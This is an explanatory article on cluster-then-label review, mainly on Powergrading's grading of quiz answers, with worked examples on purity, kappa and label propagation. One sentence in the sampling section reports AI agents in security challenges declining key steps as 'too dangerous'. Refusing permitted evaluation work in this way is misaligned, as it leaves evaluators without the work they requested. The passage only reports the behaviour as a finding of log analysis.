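# Cluster-then-label review: one human judgement per cluster, from Powergrading to AI outputs

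## What cluster-then-label review is and what it assumes

Cluster-then-label review is a way of judging a large collection of texts by having a person read only a few of them. A computer sorts the texts into groups of similar ones, a person reads and judges one text from each group, and the computer copies that judgement to the rest of the group. The texts, or items, may be students' answers to a quiz question, a chatbot's replies, or single steps in the record of an AI agent's work.

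The method exists because there is often more material than people can read. Automated monitors at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, according to company figures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Teachers face a milder form of the problem. *Powergrading* (Basu, Jacobs and Vanderwende, 2013) used 698 people's answers to each of ten questions, 6,980 in all, but was written with the far larger enrolments of online courses in mind.

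The idea is older than either case. Zhu (2007), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Literature Survey*, lists it as "cluster-and-label" and traces it to papers from 1999 and 2002. Powergrading brought it to short-answer grading, where the teacher sees a whole group and marks it with one action, perhaps after reading several of its members. Horbach and Pinkal (2018), in *Semi-Supervised Clustering for Short Answer Scoring*, simulate the stricter version, in which only one answer is read per group.

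### The procedure on twelve answers

One Powergrading question, taken from the US citizenship exam, was who becomes President if neither the President nor the Vice-President can serve. The correct answer is the Speaker of the House. The twelve answers in the table are invented, but "speaker of the senate" also appeared in the real data, where the Powergrading similarity measure wrongly accepted it.

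| Answer | Words kept | Cluster | Deserved verdict | Verdict after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| speaker of the house | speaker, house | Speaker | right | right (read) |
| the Speaker of the House | speaker, house | Speaker | right | right |
| house speaker | speaker, house | Speaker | right | right |
| the speaker of the house becomes president | speaker, house | Speaker | right | right |
| Speaker of the House of Representatives | speaker, house, representatives | Speaker | right | right |
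| the current speaker of the house | speaker, house, current | Speaker | right | right |
| speaker of the senate | speaker, senate | Speaker | **wrong** | **right** |
| secretary of state | secretary, state | Secretary | wrong | wrong (read) |
| the secretary of state | secretary, state | Secretary | wrong | wrong |
| secretary of defense | secretary, defense | Secretary | wrong | wrong |
| chief justice | chief, justice | Justice | wrong | wrong (read) |
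| chief justice of the supreme court | chief, justice, supreme, court | Justice | wrong | wrong |

The computer starts by turning each answer into features. This example uses surface features, which a program can read directly from the text. Here they are the words left after the program drops "the", "of" and anything already in the question, which is why "becomes president" disappears from the fourth answer. Another option is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts it treats as similar lie close together.

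We can then measure the distance between two answers by counting the words that appear in only one of them, ignoring "of" and "the". "Speaker of the house" is at distance 0 from "house speaker", 2 from "speaker of the senate", and 4 from "secretary of state".

To form three clusters, the computer picks three answers as starting centres, for example "the current speaker of the house", "secretary of defense" and "chief justice". It assigns every answer to the nearest centre. It then makes each cluster's medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the other members, the new centre. It repeats both steps until no answer changes cluster. Here "speaker of the house" replaces "the current speaker of the house" because its distances to the other six members are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, a total of 4, while "speaker of the senate" has a total of 14. Three other answers tie with it because they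 reduce to the same two words, and any of the four could be the centre. "Secretary of state" likewise replaces "secretary of defense". No answer then changes cluster, so the procedure stops.

Other algorithms use a centroid, the average position of the members. In the speaker cluster, the centroid has the value 1 for "speaker", 6/7 for "house", and 1/7 each for "representatives", "current" and "senate". No student's answer has these values. Zesch, Heilman and Cahill (2015), in *Reducing Annotation Efforts in Supervised Short Answer Scoring*, call such centroids "virtual" and use the real answer closest to the centroid instead. In this cluster that is "speaker of the house" again, so both rules give the same representative, the one item that the reviewer reads.

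The reviewer now reads three answers and marks one right and two wrong. Copying those verdicts to the other nine answers is called label propagation. Eleven of the twelve resulting verdicts are correct. The other wrongly gives a mark to a student who thinks that the Senate has a Speaker who succeeds to the presidency.

Two quantities describe how well this went. Purity is the share of a cluster's members that deserve the cluster's most common verdict: 6/7, or 0.86, for the speaker cluster and 1 for the other two. For a whole collection, Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2008), in *Evaluation of clustering*, add up the largest class in each cluster and divide by the number of items:

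purity = (1/N) × Σₖ maxⱼ nₖⱼ

where N is the number of items and nₖⱼ is the number of items in cluster k that deserve verdict j. The example gives (6 + 3 + 2)/12, or 0.92. Purity is easy to inflate, because it reaches 1 when every item has a cluster to itself, and the reviewer has then saved no work at all. A purity figure means little without the number of clusters next to it.

Purity also means little without the base rate, which is how common a verdict is among all the items. Half of the twelve answers are right, so a purity of 0.86 in the speaker cluster shows that the grouping is related to whether answers are right. In the Powergrading data, marking every answer right would agree with the human graders 84.6% of the time, and clusters drawn at random would have a purity of about 0.85.

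### The argument for one judgement per cluster

Horbach and Pinkal's rationale is that similar answers end up in the same cluster and are likely to deserve the same score, so a teacher can score them in one step. The full argument has four premises.

1. Items with close features deserve the same verdict.
2. The representative is typical of its cluster.
3. The verdict on the representative can be copied to items that nobody has read.
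4. The errors that remain are few and cheap.

If all four hold, one judgement per cluster is enough for the whole collection. They ask for quite different things, though.

Close items deserve the same verdict only if the distance measure reflects whatever the verdict depends on. The word count in the example does not. Replacing "house" with "senate" turns a right answer into a wrong one, while replacing "state" with "defense" leaves a wrong answer wrong, yet both move the answer by 2. Basu and colleagues call the notion of distance "subtle" for a related reason. They wanted "the Congress" to be close to a misspelled "the houses of Cngress" but some way from "the Senate and the House of Representatives", so that a teacher could treat the more precise answer separately.

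Items that deserve the same verdict need not be close to each other. There is usually more than one way to be wrong, so Horbach and Pinkal make more clusters than there are scores. But the premise does require a gap between items that deserve different verdicts. In Zhu's example of data without a gap, points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a person has labelled the point at 0.1 positive and the point at 0.9 negative. Boundaries at 0.2 and 0.6 both fit the data, but they give opposite labels to the point at 0.5. More unlabelled points would not help, since they would be evenly spread too.

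"Typical" in the premise about representatives has two easily confused meanings. A medoid is typical in that its features are central in its cluster. For propagation, it must also deserve the same verdict as most of the cluster. An algorithm can pick a central item, but no verdicts exist until someone has read some of the items. Horbach and Pinkal therefore treat a representative that always carries the majority verdict as an "oracle" condition, which is useful as an upper bound but unavailable in practice.

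A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that a cluster has n members, that there are two possible verdicts, and that a share p of the members deserves the more common one. If the representative belongs to the majority, propagation makes n(1 − p) errors. If it belongs to the minority, propagation makes np errors. A representative drawn at random is in the majority with probability p, so the expected number of errors is

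p × n(1 − p) + (1 − p) × np = 2np(1 − p),

which is 2p times the number for a majority representative. In a fairly pure cluster, then, a random choice nearly doubles the errors. In the speaker cluster the figures are 1 error with the medoid and an average of 12/7, about 1.7, with a random pick, because one time in seven the reviewer would read "speaker of the senate" and fail six students who were right. Horbach, Palmer and Wolska (2014), in *Finding a Tradeoff between Accuracy and Rater's Workload*, did find that reading the item nearest the centroid gave more accurate grades than reading a random one, in a simulation on answers by learners of German.

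Copying a verdict to unread items requires that the verdict on the representative be correct. If a grader wrongly takes a mark off the representative of a seven-answer cluster, seven students lose a mark instead of one. The verdict must also rest on something the members share, and on nothing outside the text that differs between them, such as what a user had asked for just before. A quiz easily meets this second condition because everybody answers the same question. When the right verdict is a matter of opinion, copying at least treats all the students in a cluster alike. For example, some people answered "13 states" when asked why the US flag has 13 stripes, and Basu and colleagues leave open whether a teacher should accept that or correct the confusion of states with colonies. Their three graders marked 643, 674 and 678 of the 698 answers to that question right.

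The last premise is that the remaining wrong verdicts are few and do little harm. It matters because if a wrong verdict does little harm, the other premises can fail fairly often and the method is still worth using. If every cluster's representative comes from its majority, the share of wrong verdicts is one minus the purity of the collection. At a purity of 0.99, a collection of 100,000 items therefore contains at least 1,000 wrong verdicts. Purity doesn't measure their harm, because it counts every misjudged item equally. Whether 1,000 wrong verdicts are acceptable depends on whether they are all undeserved quiz marks or include a serious error, an item whose harm if missed is far greater than that of an ordinary wrong verdict.

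### Classifiers, overviews and samples

Several other methods use the same tools, and evidence for one of them does not automatically carry over to cluster-then-label review.

Cluster-then-label review is most similar to training a classifier, in which a person labels some items and a program learns which features go with which label, then labels the rest. Because the program learns from human labels, it can give weight to "senate" and ignore "current". Ordinary clustering finishes before anyone has labelled anything, so it cannot distinguish words that affect the label from words that don't. Horbach and Pinkal note that irrelevant features hurt clustering more for this reason. However, clustering gives the teacher groups to look at as well as scores.

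Whether clustering or a classifier does better with the same number of human labels depends on the texts. On the Powergrading answers, which are a few words each, Horbach and Pinkal's basic clustering reached a kappa of 0.79 with 50 labels per question, compared with 0.70 for a classifier. Kappa measures agreement with human scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. On school answers of one to several sentences, with 150 labels per question, clustering reached 0.50 and the classifier 0.60. Zesch and colleagues combine the two methods by training a classifier on the propagated labels, so it also learns from the wrong ones.

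Reviewers can also use clustering only to get an overview. Basu and colleagues show a group of student answers about what the Declaration of Independence did, including "gave everyone rights" and "Entailed the Bill of Rights". These students have confused the Declaration with the Constitution, and a teacher who sees the group knows what to explain in the next lesson. A stray answer in the group does no harm here because no grade depends on it, but it could get the wrong mark if the teacher graded the group as a whole. Success at finding themes is therefore only weak evidence that a clustering is good enough to grade by.

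To estimate an error rate by sampling, a reviewer reads items drawn at random and uses the share of bad ones as an estimate for the whole collection, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. The unread items get no verdict. Cluster-then-label review gives every item a verdict, but it provides no margin of error because the representatives are not a random sample. In the example, one of the three representatives is right, which would suggest that 33% of the class knew the answer. Weighting each verdict by cluster size gives 7/12, or 58%. The true figure is 50%, and the reviewer cannot tell from the three representatives that either estimate is wrong.

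Reviewers sometimes sample for purposes other than estimating a rate. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random sampling from "strategic" sampling, in which reviewers choose records likely to show what they are looking for. Its worked example has 1,247 transcripts of AI agents attempting computer-security challenges, with unexpectedly low scores. Reviewers who read low-scoring transcripts found that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous". This quickly explained some of the failures, but the share of refusals among transcripts chosen for their low scores can't be used as an estimate of the share among all 1,247.

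## How Powergrading forms clusters and counts effort

The word-count distance in the twelve-answer example weights every word equally. Basu and colleagues wanted a distance that better matched a teacher's judgement of whether two answers are the same, so they trained one on examples. They then used it to group quiz answers and simulated how many actions a grader would need to mark a class of 698.

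### The answers and the graders

Two groups of paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered the same twenty questions from the US citizenship exam. One group had 100 people and the other had 698. Basu and colleagues used the smaller group's answers to ten of the questions to train the distance and to choose settings such as the number of clusters. They then tested their method on the larger group's answers to the other ten. A good test result therefore shows that the distance works for new questions and new people, at least within one kind of civics quiz.

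The test questions vary widely in how often people gave the same answer. Ignoring capitalization, the 698 people gave 57 different answers when asked what the first ten amendments to the Constitution are called, and 586 when asked what the Declaration of Independence did. The average over the ten questions is 253. Three graders each marked every test answer right or wrong.

### Learning a distance from pairs

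To make training data, one author sorted the training answers into groups that meant the same thing and left some answers ungrouped. Each grouped answer then supplied up to three pairs. The pair with an answer from its own group was an example of two answers that belong together. The pairs with an answer from a different group and with an ungrouped answer were examples of answers that don't. This gave 596 pairs.

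A program described each pair with seven numbers, after dropping common words and words from the question, as in the twelve-answer example.

| Feature of a pair | How the program computes it |
|---|---|
| Length difference | Difference between the two answers in characters |
| Shared words | Number of words with the same base form in both answers, divided by the average number of words |
| Rarest shared word | A rarity score for the least common word that the answers share |
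| Word similarity | Overlap in words, with rare words counting for more |
| Letter similarity | The same calculation with letters in place of words |
| Exact match | Whether the answers are identical once capitals are ignored |
| Wikipedia similarity | Whether the answers use words that tend to occur in the same Wikipedia articles |

The rarity weighting can make a large difference. In the twelve-answer example, "speaker of the house" and "speaker of the senate" share one of their two remaining words. A standard measure of overlap, cosine similarity, is 1 for identical word counts and 0 for answers with no word in common, and for this pair it is 0.5. Now suppose that each word's weight is the logarithm of 12 divided by the number of answers containing it. "Speaker" gets 0.54, "house" 0.69 and "senate", which occurs once, 2.48. The similarity falls to

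0.54² / (√(0.54² + 0.69²) × √(0.54² + 2.48²)) = 0.13.

Letter similarity has the opposite effect. It helps with misspellings such as "Cngress", but "speaker house" and "speaker senate" also share most of their letters, so their similarity on unweighted letter counts is 0.87.

Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, combines the seven features into one probability. It multiplies each feature f by a weight w, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

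sim(a, b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + w₇f₇))

Training finds the weights that best separate pairs of answers that belong together from pairs that don't. The distance between two answers is 1 − sim(a, b), so a pair with a 90% predicted probability of belonging together is at distance 0.1.

Basu and colleagues also tried boosted decision trees, which performed slightly worse than logistic regression when they trained on nine questions and tested on the tenth. They preferred logistic regression partly because its output can be read as a probability, so 0.5 means a pair is as likely to belong together as not. This reading is only safe when the mix of pairs is similar to the training data, where about a third belonged together. The share may be much higher in a class where nearly everyone gives the same answer.

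The training labels recorded only which answers mean the same thing, not which are right, but the distance still helped predict correctness. When the program marked an answer right if its similarity to any item on the official answer key was above 0.5, it agreed with the graders 92.9% of the time. With Wikipedia similarity alone, agreement was 82.5%, lower than the 84.6% from marking every answer right.

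### From distances to clusters

The computer calculates a distance for each of the 243,253 pairs among 698 answers. These distances don't give the answers coordinates, so a cluster has no average position to use as its centre. A medoid can serve as the centre because it can be found from the distances alone. Schubert and Rousseeuw (2020), in *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering*, add that medoid methods don't require the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly from A to C is never longer than going via B. This is useful here because the distances from the logistic regression aren't guaranteed to obey that rule.

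The main loop is the one in the twelve-answer example, starting from randomly chosen medoids. Basu and colleagues call this Partitioning Around Medoids, or PAM, but the original PAM, as Schubert and Rousseeuw describe it, searches more thoroughly. It chooses its starting medoids one at a time, each to reduce the total distance as much as possible. It then tries every swap of a medoid for a non-medoid, makes the best one, and repeats until no swap reduces the total distance.

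The simpler loop can get stuck where PAM would not. For example, suppose five items lie at positions 0, 1, 10, 11 and 21 on a line and are to be split into three clusters, with starting medoids at 0, 1 and 11. The items at 10 and 21 both join 11, which is already the medoid of that group, so the loop stops. The distances from items to their medoids add up to 11. Exchanging the medoid at 0 for the item at 21 would reduce the total to 2.

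In Powergrading, some clusters often shrank to a single answer while others grew far too large, so Basu and colleagues added a redistribution step as a partial remedy. When a cluster has at most one member, the computer divides each other cluster's mean distance to the medoid by its median distance. A ratio above 1 suggests that most members are close to the medoid and a few outliers are far away. The computer takes the cluster with the highest ratio and moves every member more than twice the median distance from the medoid into the nearly empty cluster.

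Suppose a cluster has nine members at distances 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.15, 0.4 and 0.4 from its medoid. The mean is 0.15 and the median is 0.1, so the ratio is 1.5. The two members at 0.4 are beyond the cut-off of 0.2, so they move out of the cluster.

A further change reserves the last of the ten clusters for answers that don't fit the others. This cluster has an artificial medoid at distance 0.5 from every answer, so it collects any answer further than 0.5 from all nine real medoids. Its members may have nothing in common except being unlike those nine medoids, so the premise that close items deserve the same verdict gives no reason to judge them together. The cluster also has no representative to read, because its medoid is not a real answer.

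Finally, the computer divides each cluster into five subclusters. In early trials with a single layer of ten clusters, Basu and colleagues found the clusters too mixed to give a good sense of the answers. A single layer of fifty clusters would require at least fifty actions from the teacher. With two layers, a teacher can mark a large cluster at once and then correct part of it. If a cluster of 70 answers contains a subcluster of 10 wrong ones, marking the cluster right and the subcluster wrong takes two actions, compared with eleven if there were no subcluster.

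### Actions left after three actions

Powergrading measures effort mainly by counting the actions a grader needs, after the first three, to make every mark match those of one of the human graders. An action marks a cluster, a subcluster or a single answer. Basu and colleagues simulated the grader for this test instead of having teachers use the system. The simulated grader always takes the cluster or subcluster action that adds the most correct marks. When no such action helps, it corrects the remaining answers one by one.

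On the twelve answers, without subclusters, the simulated grader would first mark the speaker cluster right, which gives six answers the correct mark. Marking the secretary cluster wrong adds three, and marking the justice cluster wrong adds two. "Speaker of the senate" is still marked incorrectly, and fixing it takes one more action. Strict cluster-then-label review would stop before that action and accept the error, while Powergrading's measure counts all the actions needed to reach zero errors.

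The simulation must look up the human grades of all seven members to calculate that marking the speaker cluster gains six correct marks. It does the same for every other cluster and subcluster before choosing the best action, so it needs every correct grade from the start. A real teacher would have to read the answers to find the best action and to notice "speaker of the senate" among them. The measure leaves out that reading time, so its totals underestimate a teacher's workload. They are more useful for comparing methods, since the simulated grader has the same information in each case.

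The main comparison also uses an answer key. Before the grader starts, the computer finds each answer's highest similarity to any item on the key, then marks a cluster or subcluster right if the average for its answers is above 0.5 and wrong otherwise. These automatic marks don't count as actions. The table gives averages over the ten questions and three graders, calculated from the paper's figures for each question.

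| Method | Actions left, with answer key | Actions left, without key |
|---|---|---|
| Powergrading clusters | 30.1 | 37.4 |
| Topic-model clusters | 76.4 | 79.0 |
| Same distance, single answers | 50.2 | – |
| Wikipedia similarity, single answers | 119.4 | – |
| Every answer marked right | 104.5 | – |

The topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which infers topics from words that occur together. Each answer goes in the cluster of its most probable topic. LDA depends on answers containing the same words, so Basu and colleagues first reduced words to their stems. Powergrading needed 61% fewer actions than LDA. Much of that gap comes from the question about who succeeds the Vice-President, where every grader needed more than 200 actions with LDA and 8 or 9 with Powergrading. Without that question, the reduction is 47%.

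Basu and colleagues also report 36% fewer actions than when the same distance marks single answers, although their figures for each question add up to a reduction of 40%. In six of the 30 combinations of question and grader, marking single answers left less work than clustering, by 11 actions at most. Many answers are identical, which may explain part of clustering's advantage. When the program marks single answers, it gives identical ones the same mark, so if ten people gave the same misjudged answer, the grader has to make ten corrections. Merging the copies would reduce this to one correction without clustering answers that are merely similar, but Basu and colleagues didn't test that option.

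A Microsoft patent application filed in August 2013 describes a slightly different version of the algorithm, with a lower cut-off for moving outliers. It reports reductions of 53% and 39%, so the exact percentages depend on such details. The application also suggests reusing a teacher's marked clusters as an answer key when another class takes the same quiz.

Many collections have no answer key, and the right-hand column applies to those. Including the first three actions, the simulated grader needed about 40 actions per question, compared with 698 to mark every answer separately and 253 to mark each distinct answer once. Clustering therefore saves a lot of marking beyond what grouping identical answers saves.

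Individual questions differ widely from the average. Microsoft Research (2014), in conference slides, listed the number of different answers to each question and the number of actions left when an answer key was used. The question on the first ten amendments had 57 different answers and left one or two actions. The question on the Declaration of Independence had 586 and left between 80 and 145 actions, about a third of the total across all questions. Factors other than variety of wording also matter, since the question on why some states have more Representatives than others had 395 different answers but left only 11 to 16 actions.

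### What the subclusters add

Basu and colleagues chose ten clusters and five subclusters on the training questions, then checked afterwards how other settings would have done on the test questions. These are some of the results, again as average actions left after three actions with an answer key:

| Clusters | 1 subcluster each | 5 subclusters each | 10 subclusters each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.5 | 41.7 | 35.4 |
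| 10 | 35.5 | 30.1 | 29.6 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 34.4 |

A single cluster with no subclusters doesn't help. It takes an average of 107.5 actions, exactly the average number of answers that a grader marked wrong, because after the grader marks every answer right, each wrong one needs its own correction. Using ten clusters reduces the count to 35.5, which accounts for most of the saving. Splitting each cluster into five subclusters saves another 5.4 actions, or 15%, and brings the count to 30.1.

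Part of the benefit comes from having two layers, not just smaller groups. Fifty undivided clusters leave 33.3 actions, while ten clusters of five subclusters, the same number of groups, leave 30.1. Using ten subclusters per cluster would have saved only another half an action and given the teacher twice as many subclusters to look through.

### Whose verdict is correct

The three graders did not always agree, so a cluster label could be correct for one and wrong for another. Basu and colleagues therefore counted actions separately for each grader. They thought a good system should help each teacher give the grades that teacher intends.

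They measured disagreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, give the formula as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of grader pairs that agree, averaged over all answers, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.992 for question 1, on the first ten amendments, and only 0.449 for question 20, on the flag's 13 stripes.

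The second figure, a kappa of 0.449, is low even though the graders agreed on about 95% of the answers to question 20. They marked 95.3% of the answers right, so two graders handing out marks at random in those proportions would agree 0.953² + 0.047² = 91.0% of the time. A kappa of 0.449 then corresponds to actual agreement of 91.0% + 0.449 × 9.0%, or about 95%. Moons and Vandervieren describe this as a known paradox of kappa, which can be low even when graders agree on nearly everything, if one verdict is very common.

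The same calculation gives the number of answers that split the graders. When three graders split over a right-or-wrong mark, two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of split answers is 1.5 times the share of disagreeing pairs.

| Question | Marked right by each grader | Kappa | Pairs agreeing | Split answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first ten amendments | 651, 652, 651 | 0.992 | 99.9% | 1 |
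| 20, stripes on the flag | 643, 674, 678 | 0.449 | 95.0% | 52 |
| 3, Declaration of Independence | 587, 587, 492 | 0.574 | 86.1% | 145 |

Question 3 has a higher kappa than question 20 but nearly three times as many answers on which the three graders disagreed. These make up about a fifth of the answers to question 3, and no mark for them can match all three graders, however good the clusters are.

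When teachers disagree about which answers are correct, a cluster's label and the number of actions it needs can both depend on who reviews it. Suppose a cluster contains only answers that explain the stripes with "13 states". A lenient teacher marks it right and a strict one marks it wrong, but the cluster is pure for both, so each needs only one action. If the cluster also contains answers that say "13 colonies", it is still pure for the lenient teacher but mixed for the strict one, who needs extra actions to separate the two answers.

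On question 3, for example, the first two graders had 80 and 87 actions left with the same clusters, while the third, who accepted 95 fewer answers, had 145. Any purity figure therefore depends on the grader or the grading rules. When only one person reads each representative, the labels also don't show whether a colleague would have decided differently.

### Projecting to larger classes

To gauge whether the method would work with 10,000 or more answers per question, Basu and colleagues drew classes of different sizes from the 698 respondents and measured how many answers had no match, averaging over 30 random orderings for each question. The share of answers with no exact copy fell slowly to a plateau of around 40%, while the share with no similar answer, according to the learned distance, fell quickly and levelled off at 2–3%. They concluded that about 97% of answers would fit into clusters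 and the rest would go into the misfit cluster, which would make much larger classes manageable.

This is encouraging, but the data stop at 698 answers, so any estimate for larger classes is extrapolation. Even if the share of unmatched answers stays at 2–3%, their number grows with the class. At 10,000 answers, 200 to 300 would each need a separate judgement.

The misfit cluster would probably also be larger than that, because an answer counts as matched in this projection if it is similar to just one other answer, while joining an ordinary cluster normally requires being within 0.5 of one of the nine medoids. Two answers with the same unusual mistake match each other, but both could still be misfits. The projection also doesn't use the grades, so an answer counts as matched even if the only answer similar to it should get the opposite grade.

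## Reading a whole cluster or reading one item

Powergrading's measure counts actions, but the same action can follow very different amounts of reading. A teacher may look through every answer in a cluster and then mark them all at once, or read one answer and let the computer copy its mark to the unread ones. People call both methods grading by cluster. The first mainly saves marking time, while the second, label propagation, also saves reading time but risks leaving exceptions unseen.

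The twelve answers about presidential succession give these totals:

| Method | Answers read | Actions | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark each answer separately | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Scan each cluster, then mark it | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Read one answer per cluster and copy | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With scanning, the fourth action corrects "speaker of the senate". Powergrading's measure doesn't count the reading needed to find that answer. Horbach and Pinkal object that teachers have to inspect every answer in a cluster, because they don't know in advance which ones need a different mark. A teacher who reads the seven answers in random order will reach "speaker of the senate" after four answers on average, but must read the rest to know that no other answer needs a different mark.

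Studies of scanning can therefore show how much time grouping saves when someone still looks at every item. We need studies of label propagation to learn how many errors get through when nobody looks at every item.

### Teachers who scan and mark

In *Divide and correct*, Brooks, Basu and colleagues (2014) tested scanning with 25 teachers. All three Powergrading authors took part, so it isn't an independent check of their idea. Each teacher used both a clustered interface and a flat list of answers, so differences in speed between teachers don't distort the comparison. The clustered interface let teachers read, grade and comment on large groups of answers at once. With it they graded substantially faster, gave students more feedback, and got a better overview of what the class had misunderstood.

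According to the 2014 conference slides from Microsoft Research, 21 of the 25 teachers preferred the clustered interface overall, 21 found it faster, 20 found it easier to use and 19 found it more effective. If the teachers had chosen by tossing coins, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 4 would happen about once in 1,100 studies. One teacher had expected the subcategories to be complicated and time-consuming, but found the interface quick and easy. Another thought it made their grading more consistent and left more time for doubtful answers. These are impressions, and neither a preference nor a faster pace shows that the marks were as accurate as with the flat list.

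The slides also give an example of the speed calculation for one question. A teacher with the flat list graded 120 answers in 20 minutes, or 6 a minute. With the clustered interface, grading 196 answers took 9 minutes, or about 21 a minute. These rates are not averages for the 25 teachers. The slides label one part of the clustered session's graph "Grading a cluster" and another "Refining and searching", so the teacher didn't spend all nine minutes marking large groups.

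In this example, clustering made grading about 3.6 times as fast. Powergrading's simulated grader needed about 40 actions for 698 answers, a seventeenth of the number needed to mark each one separately. The gap is likely due partly to the smaller class in this example, where each action covers fewer answers, and partly to reading time, which the action count leaves out.

The example works out at 10 seconds per answer with the flat list and 2.8 seconds with clusters. If we assume that those speeds hold for larger classes, and that reading and marking a representative takes 10 seconds, we can estimate the time for each method:

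| Answers to grade | Flat list | Scanning clusters | Reading 50 representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 698 | 116 minutes | 32 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 8 hours | 8 minutes |

Scanning is faster than the flat list by the same factor in both rows, but the total time still grows with class size. Label propagation takes 8 minutes in both rows because the number of clusters stays at 50. But the average cluster grows from 14 answers to 200, and the teacher still reads only one answer per cluster.

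### Confirming a group before grading it

Gradescope, a grading service from the education company Turnitin, has graders look through each group of answers before marking it. According to Gradescope's *AI-assisted grading and answer groups*, the software reads students' answers on scanned exams and suggests groups of at least two. The grader confirms a group if its answers all look the same and removes any that don't belong. The grader can also merge groups that contain the same answer. Grading starts after this review, with the largest group first, and each ungrouped answer gets its own mark.

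The grader's work is this way split into two decisions: whether each member of a group is the same answer as the others, and then, once for the whole group, what that answer is worth. The grader has had a chance to see every member before Gradescope's grading screen shows a single sample from the group, although that screen looks like label propagation. Checking that fifty students all wrote "x = 4" is also much quicker than working out fifty times how many points it deserves.

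Karayev and Gutowski write in *Design Principles of AI-Assisted Grading* that an early prototype had the word "autograde" on the screen. The design team removed it because the software only helps to form groups, and the grader has to approve them before grading. The team had also noticed that graders spend much of their time looking at the same answer from different students. Gradescope therefore aims for groups that each contain one unique answer, which is a stricter standard than Powergrading's clusters of similar answers.

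The stricter standard limits which questions the software can group by itself. Gradescope can automatically group answers to multiple-choice questions, as well as mathematical or text answers that fit on one line. For questions that also require an explanation, it recommends grouping by the final answer and then reading each student's reasoning separately. A grader can then read the work of all the students who answered 42, for example, one after another without assuming that they reached it in the same way.

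Gradescope has several smaller rules for groups that change or turn out to contain an exception. If more submissions arrive later, it tries to sort them into the existing groups and prompts the grader to confirm the groups again. A grader can open any submission in a group and mark it individually. When a student asks for a regrade, the grader can change the mark for that student alone or for the whole group, except for submissions already marked individually.

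The confirmation step still depends on the grader's attention. Clicking "confirm" records that someone accepted the group, but a tired grader could do so after glancing at the first few of two hundred similar-looking answers. The grader would then have unintentionally switched from scanning to label propagation, and the software could not detect the switch.

### Do clusters make graders more consistent?

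One teacher in the study by Brooks and colleagues thought that clusters made their grading more consistent. This could be because marking a whole cluster at once gives every answer in it the same mark. Seeing similar answers one after another might also help a grader apply the same standard to each, even when marking them separately.

Johnson-Yu, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *SimGrade*, used records from four introductory programming exams to test whether seeing similar answers affects grading. In these exams, 199 graders marked 11,171 submissions, each one student's answer to one problem. The grading software assigned submissions at random and mixed in some that senior teaching assistants had already graded. On those submissions, the graders' marks differed from the senior assistants' by 7.5 percentage points (as a root-mean-square error, which gives large differences extra weight).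 The graders were neither too strict nor too lenient overall.

For each check submission, Johnson-Yu and colleagues then measured its similarity to the closest of the three submissions the grader had seen just before it. Graders made smaller errors when they had recently seen a similar submission. A linear fit accounted for about 60% of the variation in error.

This is good evidence that similarity and accuracy go together, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. An easy problem probably produces many similar programs and few grading errors, whatever order the grader sees the programs in. Separating the two explanations would require giving graders the same submissions in different orders. Johnson-Yu and colleagues didn't run such a trial, and they list use in a real grading system as future work.

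They did simulate different grading orders for an exam with 444 students, six problems and ten graders. A random order led to an average error of 10.2%. Giving each grader a cluster of similar submissions reduced it to 3.9%, and also placing the most similar ones next to each other reduced it to 2.7%. No human graded anything in this simulation. It calculated each error from the straight line fitted to the exam records, so the results depend on the assumption that similarity causes the improvement. The figures show how well each method places similar submissions together, and how much that would reduce the error if the assumption is right.

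Clustering also made the check submissions easier to spot. Their average distance from the nearest ordinary submission given to the same grader was 0.028 with clusters and 0.008 in random order. A grader who gets a very different program after forty similar ones may guess that it is a test and grade it more carefully.

*TipsC* (2018) describes a tool that clusters students' programs. Its developers ran it on past assignments from a programming course, which graders had marked without any clusters. The variance of marks within a cluster was 47% lower on average than among all submissions to the same assignment, so similar programs tended to have similar marks. In clusters where marks varied widely, the developers found that teaching assistants had given quite different marks to programs with only minor differences.

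A cluster can therefore have mixed marks either because its programs deserve different marks or because graders marked equivalent programs differently. Purity calculated from existing marks counts both as clustering failures, although marking the whole cluster at once would correct the inconsistent grading.

Marking a cluster at once also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose 50 students give the same answer and a grader misjudges it 2% of the time. If the grader marks the answers separately and makes mistakes independently, the expected number of wrong marks is 50 × 0.02 = 1. The chance of no wrong marks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and the chance of 50 is practically zero. With a single judgement for all 50, the expected number is still 1, but there is a 98% chance of no wrong marks and a 2% chance of 50.

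A single judgement per cluster may well be better for quiz marks. Students who wrote the same thing get the same mark, and if it is wrong, a grader using Gradescope can correct all 50 marks after one complaint. This depends on somebody noticing the mistake and complaining, which students usually have a reason to do.

### Copying a verdict to unread answers

Label propagation also saves the grader the scanning time. Horbach and colleagues simulated this in 2014 on listening exercises for learners of German. Their program clustered the answers to each question by their words and letter sequences, and the simulated grader labelled one answer per cluster. The grader reached more than 85% accuracy by labelling 40% of the different answers to a question.

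The copied labels are probably less accurate than the labels overall. A simulated grader looks up the human grade for every answer it reads, so all the errors are in answers it hasn't read. If we count each different answer once, a grader with 100 answers reads 40 and copies labels to the other 60. An overall accuracy of 85% then means 15 errors among those 60, so a quarter of the copied labels would be wrong.

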